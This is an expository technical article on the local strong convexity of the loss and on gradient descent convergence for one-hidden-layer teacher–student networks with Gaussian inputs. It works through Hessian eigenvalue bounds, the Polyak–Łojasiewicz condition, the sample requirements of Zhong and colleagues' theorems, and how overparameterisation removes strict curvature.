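# Local strong convexity and gradient descent for overparameterised one-hidden-layer networks with Gaussian inputs

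## What do these results claim, and what does "overparameterised" mean?

A one-hidden-layer neural network computes several weighted sums of a list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and adds up the results. Training the network means searching for weights that reproduce a given set of outputs. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. This search is NP-complete in the worst case, as Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017) point out in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, so any guarantee needs assumptions about the data. The assumption here is that a second network of the same kind, called the teacher, produced the outputs from random Gaussian inputs. The network being trained is called the student.

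These results concern whether gradient descent, started close to the teacher's weights, reaches them, and how fast. When the student has as many hidden neurons as the teacher and the data are plentiful, the error surface near the teacher's weights is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction, and gradient descent converges exponentially fast. Strict local strong convexity fails when the student has more weights than there are training samples, or more neurons than the teacher. Researchers use the word "overparameterised" for both situations.

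### The model

The input x is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. The teacher has k hidden neurons and assigns to x the label

y = v₁⋆ φ(w₁⋆·x) + … + vₖ⋆ φ(wₖ⋆·x).

Each wᵢ⋆ is a vector of d weights, each vᵢ⋆ is a single output weight, and φ is the activation function. Common choices for φ are the ReLU (φ(z) = max(0, z)), the squared ReLU, and the S-shaped sigmoid. The labels have no noise. The student computes the same kind of sum with m neurons, whose weight vectors w₁, …, wₘ form a list W of md numbers.

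Most of the theory covers training only W, with the output weights treated as known. This loses little generality for the ReLU and its square, because scaling the input of either activation by a positive number scales its output by a fixed power of that number. wᵢ can therefore absorb the size of vᵢ, leaving only a sign, +1 or −1.

The population loss averages the squared error over the whole Gaussian distribution:

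f(W) = ½ E[(Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x) − y)²].

The empirical loss fₙ(W) replaces the expectation E with the average over n training samples. A computer can only minimise fₙ, while f describes the limit of unlimited data. Both equal zero when the student copies the teacher. Gradient descent on either one repeats the update

W ← W − η ∇f(W),

where ∇f is the gradient, the vector of first derivatives, and η is the step size.

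### Conditions that make gradient descent fast

The Hessian ∇²f(W) is the md × md matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues measure curvature along perpendicular directions. Write ∇²f(W) ⪰ λI when every eigenvalue is at least λ. A function is convex on a convex region if this holds with λ = 0 throughout it, and strongly convex if it holds with one positive constant:

∇²f(W) ⪰ λI for every W in the region, λ > 0.

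Strong convexity constrains the curvature in every direction at once, which is more than gradient descent needs. One-point strong convexity constrains only the direction that matters, the one leading back to a chosen minimum W⋆:

⟨∇f(W), W − W⋆⟩ ≥ λ‖W − W⋆‖².

*Convergence Analysis of Two-layer Neural Networks with ReLU Activation* (2017) gives the intuition that, at every step, a positive fraction of the negative gradient points towards the optimum. The constant λ must be strictly positive. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) note in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* that if λ = 0, the gradient could be almost perpendicular to the direction of the minimum, and steps along it would make almost no progress.

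The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition drops the chosen minimum altogether. With f⋆ for the lowest value of the loss, it requires

½‖∇f(W)‖² ≥ μ(f(W) − f⋆), μ > 0.

The PL condition requires the slope to stay steep wherever the loss is still high. The inequality does not involve the distance to a particular solution, so a function can satisfy it and have infinitely many minima. Take a single linear neuron with two weights a and b and one training sample, with input (1, 1) and label 1. The loss is ½(a + b − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the line a + b = 1. The Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so strong convexity fails. One-point strong convexity around any minimum also fails, because the gradient is zero at every other point on the line. The PL condition still holds, with μ = 2.

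For functions whose curvature is at most M₀, strong convexity implies one-point strong convexity at the minimum, which implies the PL condition. One-point strong convexity gives ‖∇f(W)‖ ≥ λ‖W − W⋆‖, and the curvature limit gives f(W) − f⋆ ≤ (M₀/2)‖W − W⋆‖², so PL holds with μ = λ²/M₀. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) adds several other conditions to this chain of implications and gives a two-line proof that PL suffices for exponential convergence. A step of size 1/M₀ lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f(W)‖²/(2M₀), which under PL is at least μ/M₀ times the remaining gap f(W) − f⋆.

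### Why bounded curvature gives a contraction

Under strong convexity the weights themselves converge, and the argument is short. Zhong and colleagues use it for the empirical loss. Suppose that all Hessian eigenvalues of fₙ lie between m₀ > 0 and M₀ everywhere on the straight segment from the current weights W to the teacher's weights W⋆. (The constant m₀ has nothing to do with the width m.) Let Δ = W − W⋆. Since the labels are noiseless, the gradient at W⋆ is zero. Integrating the second derivative along the segment therefore gives

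∇fₙ(W) = HΔ,

where H is the average Hessian over the segment, with eigenvalues again between m₀ and M₀. After one step of size η the squared distance to the teacher is

‖Δ − ηHΔ‖² = ‖Δ‖² − 2η⟨Δ, HΔ⟩ + η²‖HΔ‖².

The upper curvature bound gives ‖HΔ‖² ≤ M₀⟨Δ, HΔ⟩. Choosing η = 1/M₀ cancels half of the middle term and leaves

‖Δ − ηHΔ‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖² − (1/M₀)⟨Δ, HΔ⟩ ≤ (1 − m₀/M₀)‖Δ‖².

Each step multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − m₀/M₀. If the curvature in the steepest direction is 100 times that in the shallowest, every step removes at least 1% of the squared distance. About 1,375 steps then reduce it by a factor of a million, and another 1,375 reduce it by the same factor again. This is called linear convergence because the number of correct digits grows linearly with the number of steps. Each step also brings the weights closer to W⋆, so they never leave a ball around the teacher in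 which the curvature bounds hold.

The only difficult step is proving the hypothesis, which means showing from a finite sample that m₀ is positive over a neighbourhood of useful size.

### Why the claim is local

No such bound can hold over the whole weight space, because when all output weights are equal, swapping two student neurons leaves the network's output unchanged. For a ReLU teacher with perpendicular weight vectors of length one, Safran and colleagues prove that a student with the same number of neurons, k, has exactly k! isolated global minima (3,628,800 for ten neurons), one for each ordering of the neurons.

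A convex function cannot have separate minima, because every point between two minima must also be a minimum. The loss is not convex when k = 2. Halfway between the two orderings of the teacher neurons, both student neurons equal the average of the two teacher neurons. With a = w₁⋆·x and b = w₂⋆·x, the student outputs max(0, a + b), while the teacher outputs max(0, a) + max(0, b). These outputs agree when a and b have the same sign, and otherwise differ by the smaller of |a| and |b|. Averaging half the squared difference gives a loss of 1/4 − 1/(2π), about 0.091, whereas convexity would require zero.

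Reordered copies of the teacher are harmless in themselves because each is a perfect solution, but gradient descent can get stuck in bad local minima. In Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, simulated training at matched width from 10,000 random starts often settled at one of several discrete loss levels above zero. The natural plan is therefore to prove that descent succeeds from inside some neighbourhood of a global minimum, then find a separate procedure that lands in that neighbourhood. Zhong and colleagues do this, using a method based on tensor decomposition to find the starting point.

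Gradient descent is safe inside a neighbourhood of strong convexity, but it may well succeed far outside it. Karimi and colleagues give the example x² + 3 sin²(x), whose curvature turns negative before x reaches 1. The function still satisfies the PL condition on the whole line, so gradient descent converges linearly from any starting point. A small radius in a local theorem can therefore be due to the method of proof as much as to the algorithm's behaviour.

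### Two meanings of "overparameterised"

"Overparameterised" describes the student's size relative to something else, and authors disagree about what. In *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017) call a network overparameterised when it has more parameters than there are observations. Huang and colleagues instead compare the student with the teacher. They call the student "well-specified" when m = k and overparameterised when m > k, and they warn that practitioners commonly mean something different. The notation adds to the confusion, because n is the number of samples in the work of Zhong and colleagues but the number of student neurons in that of Safran and colleagues.

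In one experiment by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues, the student network has more weights than there are samples. The input dimension is d = 10, there are n = 100 samples, and the teacher and student have 13 neurons each. The student has no more neurons than the teacher, but its hidden layer has 130 weights and only 100 labels to fit. At the teacher's weights, the Hessian of the empirical loss has rank at most 100, so the loss has no curvature in at least 30 independent directions.

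An example of extra neurons, still with d = 10, is a student with two ReLU neurons learning from a teacher with a single ReLU neuron w⋆. The student has only 20 weights, and the training set can be arbitrarily large. But student neurons αw⋆ and (1 − α)w⋆ reproduce the teacher exactly for every α between 0 and 1, so these solutions form a line segment.

More data can fix the first problem but not the second. When the widths match and there are no more neurons than inputs, the flat directions come from having too few samples, and adding enough of them restores strict curvature. With extra neurons, the population loss itself has flat directions. A student can meet either condition, both or neither.

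### What is known in each regime

For matched width and ample data, Zhong and colleagues require n to be at least d times a polynomial in k, log d and quantities describing how well-conditioned the teacher's weights are. Their curvature bound holds with high probability at any weights chosen independently of the samples, so they must draw fresh samples for every step. Fu, Chi and Liang (2018), in *Guaranteed Recovery of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks via Cross Entropy*, prove strong convexity over the whole neighbourhood at once, so they need no fresh samples, but their result is for sigmoid neurons and a classification loss rather than the squared loss.

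With more weights than samples, the solutions that fit the data perfectly typically form a curved surface. *Fit without fear* (2021) explains that the loss can be convex near such a solution only if the solution set is flat there, like a line or a plane, so a curved set rules out even non-strict local convexity. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020) concludes that convexity is the wrong framework here "even locally", and uses a form of the PL condition instead. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues show that the training loss shrinks by a fixed factor per step from a close start, but zero training loss no longer identifies the teacher.

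Safran and colleagues prove that with extra neurons in the ReLU setting above, local convexity, one-point strong convexity and the PL condition all fail around every global minimum at which the loss is differentiable. In *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (2021), Zhou, Ge and Jin prove an inequality weaker than PL for a related network with absolute-value activations: ‖∇f(W)‖ ≥ κ f(W) once the loss is small. The difference is large near the solution. At a loss of one millionth, PL guarantees a gradient norm of order one thousandth, while this inequality guarantees only order one millionth.

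The slowdown is real, not a weakness of the proofs, at least for a single ReLU teacher neuron. Xu and Du (2023) prove in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* that the loss after T steps falls exponentially in T with one student neuron, but only like T⁻³ with two or more. At the T⁻³ rate, making the loss 1,000 times smaller takes ten times as many steps in total.

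| Regime | Condition | Shape of the loss near a perfect solution | Guarantee for gradient descent | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched width, ample data | m = k ≤ d, and n at least d times a polynomial factor | Strictly strongly convex | From a close start, squared distance to the teacher shrinks by a factor 1 − m₀/M₀ per step, for smooth activations | Zhong and colleagues; Fu and colleagues for a classification loss |
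| More weights than samples | n < md | Flat directions; a PL-type inequality can still hold | From a close start, training loss shrinks by a fixed factor per step | Soltanolkotabi and colleagues |
| Extra neurons | m > k, even with unlimited data | Not locally convex; one-point strong convexity and PL also fail (ReLU) | From a low starting loss, loss below ε after order 1/ε steps (absolute value); order T⁻³ from a small random start (one ReLU teacher neuron) | Safran and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues; Xu and Du |

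Some cases fall under neither theorem. Zhong and colleagues assume no more neurons than inputs. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues assume at least as many neurons as inputs, and a sample no larger than a constant times d². A matched-width network with 100 inputs and 5 neurons has 500 hidden weights, so 300 samples are too few for strict curvature. It also has too few neurons for Soltanolkotabi and colleagues' theorem.

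## Why is the loss strongly convex near the teacher when the widths match?

The lower curvature bound m₀ from the contraction argument is easiest to find at the teacher's weights, where the Hessian has a simple form.

### The Hessian at the teacher's weights

Let r(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ⋆ φ(wᵢ·x) − y be the residual, the student's output minus the label. The Hessian of the population loss consists of one d × d block for each pair of neurons. For two different neurons j and l, the block is

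∂²f/∂wⱼ∂wₗ = E[vⱼ⋆vₗ⋆ φ′(wⱼ·x) φ′(wₗ·x) xxᵀ].

The diagonal blocks have the same form with j = l, plus an extra term E[r(x) vⱼ⋆ φ″(wⱼ·x) xxᵀ]. Only this extra term can produce negative curvature, because the rest of the matrix is an average of squares. At the teacher's weights the residual is zero for every input, so the extra term vanishes. If each wᵢ moves in a direction uᵢ, the curvature along the combined direction u = (u₁, …, uₖ) is

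uᵀ∇²f(W⋆)u = E[(Σᵢ vᵢ⋆ φ′(wᵢ⋆·x)(uᵢ·x))²].

The sum inside the square is the first-order change in the student's output. The curvature is zero only if the neurons' contributions to this change cancel for almost every input. It is therefore strictly positive in every direction exactly when the kd functions φ′(wᵢ⋆·x)xⱼ are linearly independent.

In some networks, the movements of different neurons can cancel. If two teacher neurons have the same weights and the same output weight, one student neuron can move by u and the other by −u without changing the output to first order. With a linear activation, φ′ = 1 everywhere, so any movement with Σᵢ vᵢ⋆uᵢ = 0 leaves the output unchanged.

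If the labels carried Gaussian noise of variance 1, this matrix would be the Fisher information matrix for the hidden weights, which measures how precisely data can determine them. A network is irreducible if no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) credits Fukumizu (1996) with showing that irreducibility is sufficient for this kind of matrix to be positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive) under any positive continuous input density. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) cites an earlier result that irreducibility is also necessary for shallow sigmoidal networks. Positive curvature at the teacher therefore doesn't require Gaussian inputs. The speed of gradient descent depends on how large the curvature is, which the Gaussian assumption makes it possible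 to calculate.

### Two perpendicular ReLU neurons

Suppose there are two inputs and two ReLU teacher neurons, w₁⋆ = (1, 0) and w₂⋆ = (0, 1), both with output weight 1. The ReLU's derivative is 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones, so each diagonal block of the Hessian is the expectation of xxᵀ times the indicator of a half-plane, which equals ½I. The off-diagonal block instead uses the indicator of the quadrant where both inputs are positive, so its diagonal entries are 1/4 and its off-diagonal entries are 1/(2π).

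The four eigenvalues are 1/2 ± (1/4 ± 1/(2π)):

| Movement of the student neurons | Eigenvalue | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ = (1, 1), u₂ = (−1, −1) | 1/4 − 1/(2π) | 0.091 |
| u₁ = (1, −1), u₂ = (−1, 1) | 1/4 + 1/(2π) | 0.409 |
| u₁ = u₂ = (1, −1) | 3/4 − 1/(2π) | 0.591 |
| u₁ = u₂ = (1, 1) | 3/4 + 1/(2π) | 0.909 |

The loss curves least in the direction where the two neurons' weights move in opposite ways. When both inputs are positive, both neurons are active and their changes cancel exactly. When both inputs are negative, neither neuron is active. The output therefore changes only when the inputs have opposite signs. It then changes by x₁ + x₂ or its negative, and the two inputs partly offset each other. Because this offset is only partial, the curvature is small but positive.

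Safran and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that the same value, 0.091, holds beyond two neurons. The Hessian is at least (1/4 − 1/(2π))I at every global minimum for any number of perpendicular ReLU teacher neurons of length one, provided the widths match and k ≤ d. They print the loss without the factor ½, but their Hessian has ½I in its diagonal blocks, which is correct for the loss with that factor. For the loss as printed, every eigenvalue doubles, so the theorem still holds and the bound improves to 1/2 − 1/π, about 0.18.

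Their proof splits the Hessian into two matrices whose smallest eigenvalues are 1/4 and −1/(2π), and concludes that the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue is strictly larger than their sum, 1/4 − 1/(2π). The inequality should not be strict, because the two-neuron example attains the sum exactly. Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, derive the spectrum at the teacher for d = k ≥ 6 and confirm that these larger networks attain it too. The eigenvalue 1/4 − 1/(2π) occurs k(k−1)/2 times, which for ten neurons is 45 of the 100 eigenvalues.

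The largest eigenvalue grows roughly as k/4. With ten neurons it is about 3.1, or 34 times the smallest. So for perpendicular ReLU neurons, widening both networks leaves the smallest curvature unchanged but increases the largest, which slows gradient descent.

### Which activations qualify

Zhong and colleagues extend the calculation to other activations and to teacher weights that are not perpendicular. They require three properties of φ:

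- **Bounded, non-negative slope.** 0 ≤ φ′(z) ≤ L₁|z|ᵖ for some constants L₁ > 0 and p ≥ 0. The exponent p is 0 for the ReLU and 1 for the squared ReLU.
- **Non-linearity.** A quantity ρ(σ) is positive for every σ > 0.
- **Smoothness or piecewise linearity.** Either φ″ is bounded everywhere, or φ″ is zero except at finitely many points.

To define ρ, let z be a standard normal number and let

α_q(σ) = E[φ′(σz) z^q], β_q(σ) = E[φ′(σz)² z^q].

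Then

ρ(σ) = min{β₀ − α₀² − α₁², β₂ − α₁² − α₂², α₀α₂ − α₁²}.

Here σ is the typical size of a neuron's input wᵢ⋆·x. For the ReLU, α₀, α₂, β₀ and β₂ all equal 1/2 and α₁ = 1/√(2π), so all three expressions equal 1/4 − 1/(2π), the smallest eigenvalue in the two-neuron example. For the linear function, α₀, α₂, β₀ and β₂ equal 1 and α₁ = 0, so β₀ − α₀² − α₁² = 0 and ρ = 0.

The expression β₀ − α₀² − α₁² is the mean squared distance between φ′(σz) and the best-fitting straight line in z, and β₂ − α₁² − α₂² is the same distance for zφ′(σz). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, α₀α₂ − α₁² is positive whenever the slope φ′ is non-negative and not zero everywhere. A non-negative φ′ can be a straight-line function of z only if it is constant, so among activations that satisfy the slope condition, only linear ones have ρ = 0.

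Zhong and colleagues list the ReLU, leaky ReLU and squared ReLU as qualifying activations, along with every smooth, non-linear, non-decreasing function whose derivative is bounded and symmetric, such as the sigmoid, tanh and the error function. The straight-line argument also covers softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), whose derivative is not symmetric. The quadratic activation z² does not qualify. Neither does GELU, a common activation in modern language models, because it decreases for some inputs. The theorem therefore does not apply to GELU, but this does not show that the curvature vanishes.

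| Activation | ρ(σ) |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.091 |
| Leaky ReLU (slope 0.01 for negative inputs) | 0.089 |
| Squared ReLU | 0.27σ² |
| tanh, σ = 0.1 | 0.00018 |
| tanh, σ = 1 | 0.049 |
| tanh, σ = 10 | 0.00005 |
| Linear | 0 |

Two of these entries correct the paper's table. The table has 0.27σ for the squared ReLU, but the definition gives (4/π − 1)σ². The tanh figures are also mislabelled "sigmoid". The average slope in that column is 0.99 at σ = 0.1, but the slope of the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) never exceeds 1/4. The sigmoid is a stretched and shrunken tanh, and its ρ(2) is 0.049/16, or about 0.003.

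For tanh, both very small and very large weights make ρ tiny. Small weights keep the neuron's input near zero, where tanh is almost a straight line. Large weights put most inputs on the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is almost zero. The ReLU has neither problem because its slope depends only on the sign of its input.

### From perpendicular weights to general weights

For perpendicular teacher vectors of length one, the numbers wᵢ⋆·x are independent. Zhong and colleagues expand the expected square and rearrange it into five non-negative terms. Suppose first that d = k and the teacher vectors are the coordinate axes, and place the vectors vᵢ⋆uᵢ side by side as the columns of a k × k matrix P. Two of the five terms are

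(β₀ − α₀² − α₁²) × (sum of squared off-diagonal entries of P)

and

(β₂ − α₁² − α₂²) × (sum of squared diagonal entries of P).

Dropping the other three terms leaves at least ρ times the sum of all squared entries. In the shallowest direction of the two-neuron example, all three dropped terms are zero, so the bound is exact there. The proof doesn't use α₀α₂ − α₁² in this step, but uses it later to control sampling error.

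General teacher weights require a measure of how far they are from perpendicular. Treat W⋆ as the d × k matrix whose columns are the teacher's weight vectors, and let σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σₖ be its singular values. The largest, σ₁, is the most that W⋆ can stretch a vector, and σₖ is the least. Two condition numbers then enter the bound:

κ = σ₁/σₖ, λ = σ₁σ₂⋯σₖ/σₖᵏ.

The proof reduces the general case to the perpendicular one in three steps.

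1. Split each movement uᵢ into a part inside the k-dimensional space that the teacher vectors span and a part perpendicular to it. Gaussian inputs have independent components in these two spaces, so the two parts contribute separately to the curvature.
2. Use the numbers sᵢ = wᵢ⋆·x as coordinates in the k-dimensional space. They are correlated, but their joint density is everywhere at least 1/λ times the density of independent normal variables with standard deviation σₖ. Replacing the true density with this smaller one costs a factor of λ.
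3. Apply the bound for perpendicular weights, with ρ evaluated at σₖ. The change of coordinates can shorten a movement by a factor of up to κ. Curvature depends on squared length, so this costs a factor of κ².

Let v_min be the smallest absolute output weight. The result is

∇²f(W⋆) ⪰ v_min² ρ(σₖ)/(κ²λ) · I.

If the teacher vectors are perpendicular and have equal lengths, κ = λ = 1. Otherwise λ can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even when κ stays fixed. For five neurons with singular values 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2, κ is 2 and λ is the product of the singular values, about 6.6. For twenty neurons with singular values evenly spaced from 1 to 2, κ is still 2 but λ is about 2,200, so the lower bound on the curvature is about 330 times smaller than for five neurons.

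The bound is small partly because the loss really is nearly flat when two teacher neurons are almost parallel. For two ReLU teacher neurons of length one at an angle θ, with output weights of 1, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is exactly (θ − sin θ)/(2π), and κ = λ = 1/tan(θ/2). At 10 degrees this eigenvalue is about 0.00014, and the bound gives 0.00006. Both shrink in proportion to θ³ as the neurons become parallel, so a better proof could not avoid this decrease.

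In other cases the bound is small because of the method of proof. For example, suppose twenty perpendicular ReLU teacher neurons have lengths evenly spaced from 1 to 2, again with output weights of 1. Their singular values are these lengths, so the bound is about 0.00001. But the ReLU's derivative does not depend on the length of the weight vector, so the Hessian is the same as for vectors of length one. Its smallest eigenvalue is still 0.091, about 8,700 times the bound.

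### The theorem for nearby weights and finite samples

Theorem 4.2 of Zhong and colleagues extends the curvature bounds to the empirical loss and to weights near the teacher. The appendix gives the exponents. Let ‖W‖ be the largest singular value of W, v_max the largest absolute output weight, and t ≥ 1 a parameter that sets the desired confidence. The theorem leaves the positive constants c, c₁ and c₂ unspecified. It requires that the activation have the three properties above, that W not depend on the samples, and that two further conditions hold.

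The weights must be close to the teacher's:

‖W − W⋆‖ ≤ c · v_min⁴ ρ(σₖ)² / (k² κ⁵ λ² v_max⁴ σ₁⁴ᵖ) · ‖W⋆‖.

There must be enough samples:

n ≥ d · poly(log d, t) · k² v_max⁴ τ κ⁸ λ² σ₁⁴ᵖ / (v_min⁴ ρ(σₖ)²).

Here poly(log d, t) is a polynomial in log d and t. The factor τ is (3σ₁/2)⁴ᵖ divided by the smallest value of ρ(σ)² for σ between σₖ/2 and 3σ₁/2. It allows for student neurons whose weights are somewhat shorter or longer than the teacher's.

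Under these conditions,

c₁ v_min² ρ(σₖ)/(κ²λ) · I ⪯ ∇²fₙ(W) ⪯ c₂ k v_max² σ₁²ᵖ · I

with probability at least 1 − d^(−Ω(t)), where Ω(t) means at least a constant times t. The two sides supply the constants m₀ and M₀ for gradient descent.

The linear growth in d is the right order, apart from logarithmic factors, because there are kd student weights to determine. The other factors are much less favourable. For five ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length one and output weights ±1, κ = λ = τρ² = 1. The permitted distance is then cρ²/k², or about 0.00033c, where c is an unspecified constant. The sample requirement is about 370,000 per input dimension, before the logarithmic factor.

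Poor conditioning raises the sample requirement further. In the example with singular values evenly spaced from 1 to 2, going from five neurons to twenty multiplies the requirement by about 1.75 million. A factor of 16 comes from k², and the rest comes from λ². The theorem's requirement is polynomial in λ, but λ can grow exponentially with k. The theorem gives a sufficient sample size, which may greatly exceed what training needs. The twenty perpendicular ReLU neurons of unequal length have the same λ, yet their curvature at the teacher does not deteriorate.

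Safran and colleagues show that the population loss is strongly convex close enough to the teacher, because the Hessian's eigenvalues change continuously with the weights and so all stay positive there. This argument avoids the large factors, but it gives no sample size and no radius for the neighbourhood, so a user cannot tell how close the starting point must be.

### How the proof handles sampling and distance

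Corresponding eigenvalues of two symmetric matrices differ by at most the norm of the difference between the matrices. So the loss is strongly convex near the teacher if ∇²fₙ(W) differs from ∇²f(W⋆) by less than, say, half of the smallest eigenvalue of ∇²f(W⋆). The difference comes from using a finite sample and from moving away from the teacher.

Each block of the empirical Hessian is mostly an average of the matrices φ′(wᵢ·x)φ′(wₗ·x)xxᵀ over the samples. The matrix Bernstein inequality bounds the sampling error of such an average, but its standard form requires bounded matrices, and Gaussian inputs are unbounded. Zhong and colleagues therefore cut off the rare very large inputs, apply the inequality to the rest, and show that the cut-off changes little. A relative error of ε requires a number of samples proportional to d/ε². Since ε must be smaller than the curvature, which is proportional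 to ρ/λ, the required number of samples includes a factor of λ²/ρ².

How the Hessian changes as the weights move away from the teacher depends on the activation. If φ″ is bounded, a small movement changes φ′ by a proportional amount. It also makes the residual non-zero, which brings back the term with φ″, but the residual is proportional to the distance too. The Hessian therefore changes by at most a constant times ‖W − W⋆‖, where the constant depends on k and the size of the weights. So the loss stays strongly convex within a distance of W⋆ that is proportional to the curvature there.

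A piecewise-linear activation such as the ReLU has a discontinuous derivative. The derivatives φ′(wᵢ·x) and φ′(wᵢ⋆·x) differ only when x lies between the two hyperplanes where wᵢ·x and wᵢ⋆·x change sign, which happens with probability at most of order ‖W − W⋆‖/σₖ. The proof then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which replaces this probability with its square root, so the bound on the change in the Hessian is proportional to the square root of the distance. The permitted distance is therefore proportional to the square of the curvature, which is why the radius in the theorem contains ρ² and λ².

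The square root is avoidable for the ReLU. Whether x falls between the two hyperplanes depends only on its direction within the plane of wᵢ and wᵢ⋆, so the average of (u·x)² over that region is proportional to the region's probability. This sharper calculation would enlarge the permitted radius.

A more serious limitation for the ReLU is that a positive Hessian at almost every W does not make the empirical loss convex. For one neuron and one sample with a positive label y, the loss ½(max(0, w·x) − y)² is constant while w·x is negative, but its slope in w·x drops from 0 to −y as w·x becomes positive. A convex function's slope cannot decrease. The Hessian does not capture this drop because it is undefined where the drop occurs. Zhong and colleagues therefore prove linear convergence only for smooth activations, which include the squared ReLU but not the ReLU. The population loss does not have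 this problem, because Safran and colleagues show that averaging over Gaussian inputs makes it twice continuously differentiable wherever every student neuron has a nonzero weight vector.

### Why the theorem needs k ≤ d

The theorem requires linearly independent teacher vectors, so there can be at most d of them. The requirement comes from the comparison of densities. If the vectors are linearly dependent, one of the numbers wᵢ⋆·x is determined by the others, so together they have no density in k dimensions. Then σₖ = 0, κ and λ are infinite, and the lower bound on the curvature is zero.

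The Hessian can still be positive definite in this case, although Zhong and colleagues remark that it is not. Their bound just no longer guarantees it. Two identical neurons create a flat direction, as the earlier cancellation showed. But for ReLU neurons, the Hessian is positive definite if no two teacher vectors lie on the same line through the origin and no output weight is zero.

Suppose the output change Σᵢ vᵢ⋆ φ′(wᵢ⋆·x)(uᵢ·x) is zero for almost every input. As x crosses the hyperplane wᵢ⋆·x = 0, only neuron i switches on, and the sum jumps by vᵢ⋆(uᵢ·x). This jump must be zero everywhere on the hyperplane, so uᵢ must be a multiple of wᵢ⋆, say cᵢwᵢ⋆. The sum then becomes Σᵢ vᵢ⋆cᵢ max(0, wᵢ⋆·x). Each term with cᵢ ≠ 0 has a bend at its own hyperplane that no other term can cancel, so every cᵢ must be zero and there is no flat direction.

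The population loss can be strongly convex near a teacher even where the general theorem gives no guarantee. One example is a teacher with three ReLU neurons in the plane, so that k > d, whose weight vectors have length one and are 120 degrees apart. These vectors sum to zero, so they are linearly dependent. With output weights of 1, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is still positive, at 1/3 − √3/(2π), or about 0.058. Its eigenvector corresponds to rotating all three neurons by the same small angle.

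## How does gradient descent converge from a nearby start with finite data?

The curvature theorem holds only for weights that do not depend on the samples, so Zhong and colleagues draw new samples for every step of gradient descent. Later proofs use the same training set at every step, as practitioners do.

### One step on a fresh batch

Theorem 4.4 of Zhong and colleagues describes a single step. It has three assumptions: the current weights W are as close to the teacher as the curvature theorem requires, a batch drawn independently of W is as large as that theorem requires, and the activation has a bounded second derivative. A step of size 1/M₀ then leads to new weights W′ with

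‖W′ − W⋆‖_F² ≤ (1 − m₀/M₀) ‖W − W⋆‖_F²

with probability at least 1 − d^(−Ω(t)). The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries, so it measures the ordinary distance between two lists of weights. The constants m₀ and M₀ are the lower and upper curvature bounds, and their ratio M₀/m₀ is of order

k κ² λ (v_max/v_min)² σ₁²ᵖ / ρ(σₖ).

After T such steps the distance to the teacher has shrunk by a factor of at least (1 − m₀/M₀)^(T/2). To reduce it to a fraction ε of its starting value, it is enough to take

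T ≥ 2 (M₀/m₀) ln(1/ε).

The theorem measures closeness by the largest singular value of W − W⋆, which is never more than the Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm shrinks at every step, so if the starting point meets the distance condition in that norm, every later iterate does too.

For five perpendicular teacher neurons of length one with squared ReLU activations and output weights ±1, the eigenvalues of the population Hessian at the teacher's weights run from 1 − 2/π, about 0.36, to about 11.1, a ratio of about 30. If these values held throughout the neighbourhood, the theorem would guarantee a hundredfold reduction in distance after about 276 steps and a millionfold reduction after about 827. Gradient descent would actually need at most half as many steps. When the eigenvalues of the average Hessian H lie between m₀ and M₀, the matrix I − H/M₀ multiplies the length of every vector by at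 most 1 − m₀/M₀, so each step multiplies the squared distance by at most (1 − m₀/M₀)².

The proof needs the curvature bounds to hold at all of the infinitely many points on the segment from W to W⋆. Zhong and colleagues place d^((p+1)/2) evenly spaced anchor points on the segment, or d points for the squared ReLU. The anchors depend only on W and W⋆, so they are independent of the batch, and the curvature theorem applies to each one. A lemma then extends the bounds from each anchor to the short stretch of the segment around it. The probability that the bounds fail at one or more anchors is at most the sum of the failure probabilities at each anchor, and a slightly larger t keeps this sum small.

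This argument fails for the ReLU because the empirical gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off for some sample. Integrating the Hessian along the segment leaves out these jumps, so the integral does not give the full change in the gradient.

### Why each step needs new samples, and what they cost

When the weights depend on the batch, the empirical loss can be flat around them, even for a single neuron. Given d Gaussian samples in d dimensions, there is almost surely a weight vector w with w·x = −1 for every sample. A ReLU neuron with these weights is inactive on the whole batch, so the empirical loss is constant near w. A neuron with weights fixed in advance would be active on about half of the samples. After one step of gradient descent, the weights depend on the batch, so the curvature theorem no longer applies to them, although gradient descent is not designed to find weights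 like w.

Zhong and colleagues therefore split the data into T + 1 parts, one for finding the starting point and one for each step. The total number of samples is the batch size times the number of steps, so it grows like d log(1/ε). In the squared ReLU example, reducing the distance a hundredfold at the theorem's rate would require about 276 separate batches. The failure probabilities also add up over the steps.

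The extra factor of log(1/ε) in the sample size is an artefact of the proof. The labels are noiseless, so the teacher's weights W⋆ have zero loss on every batch. If the curvature bounds held throughout the neighbourhood for one fixed batch, the contraction argument would apply to every step on that batch. The weights would then converge to W⋆ exactly, and higher accuracy would require more computation but no more samples.

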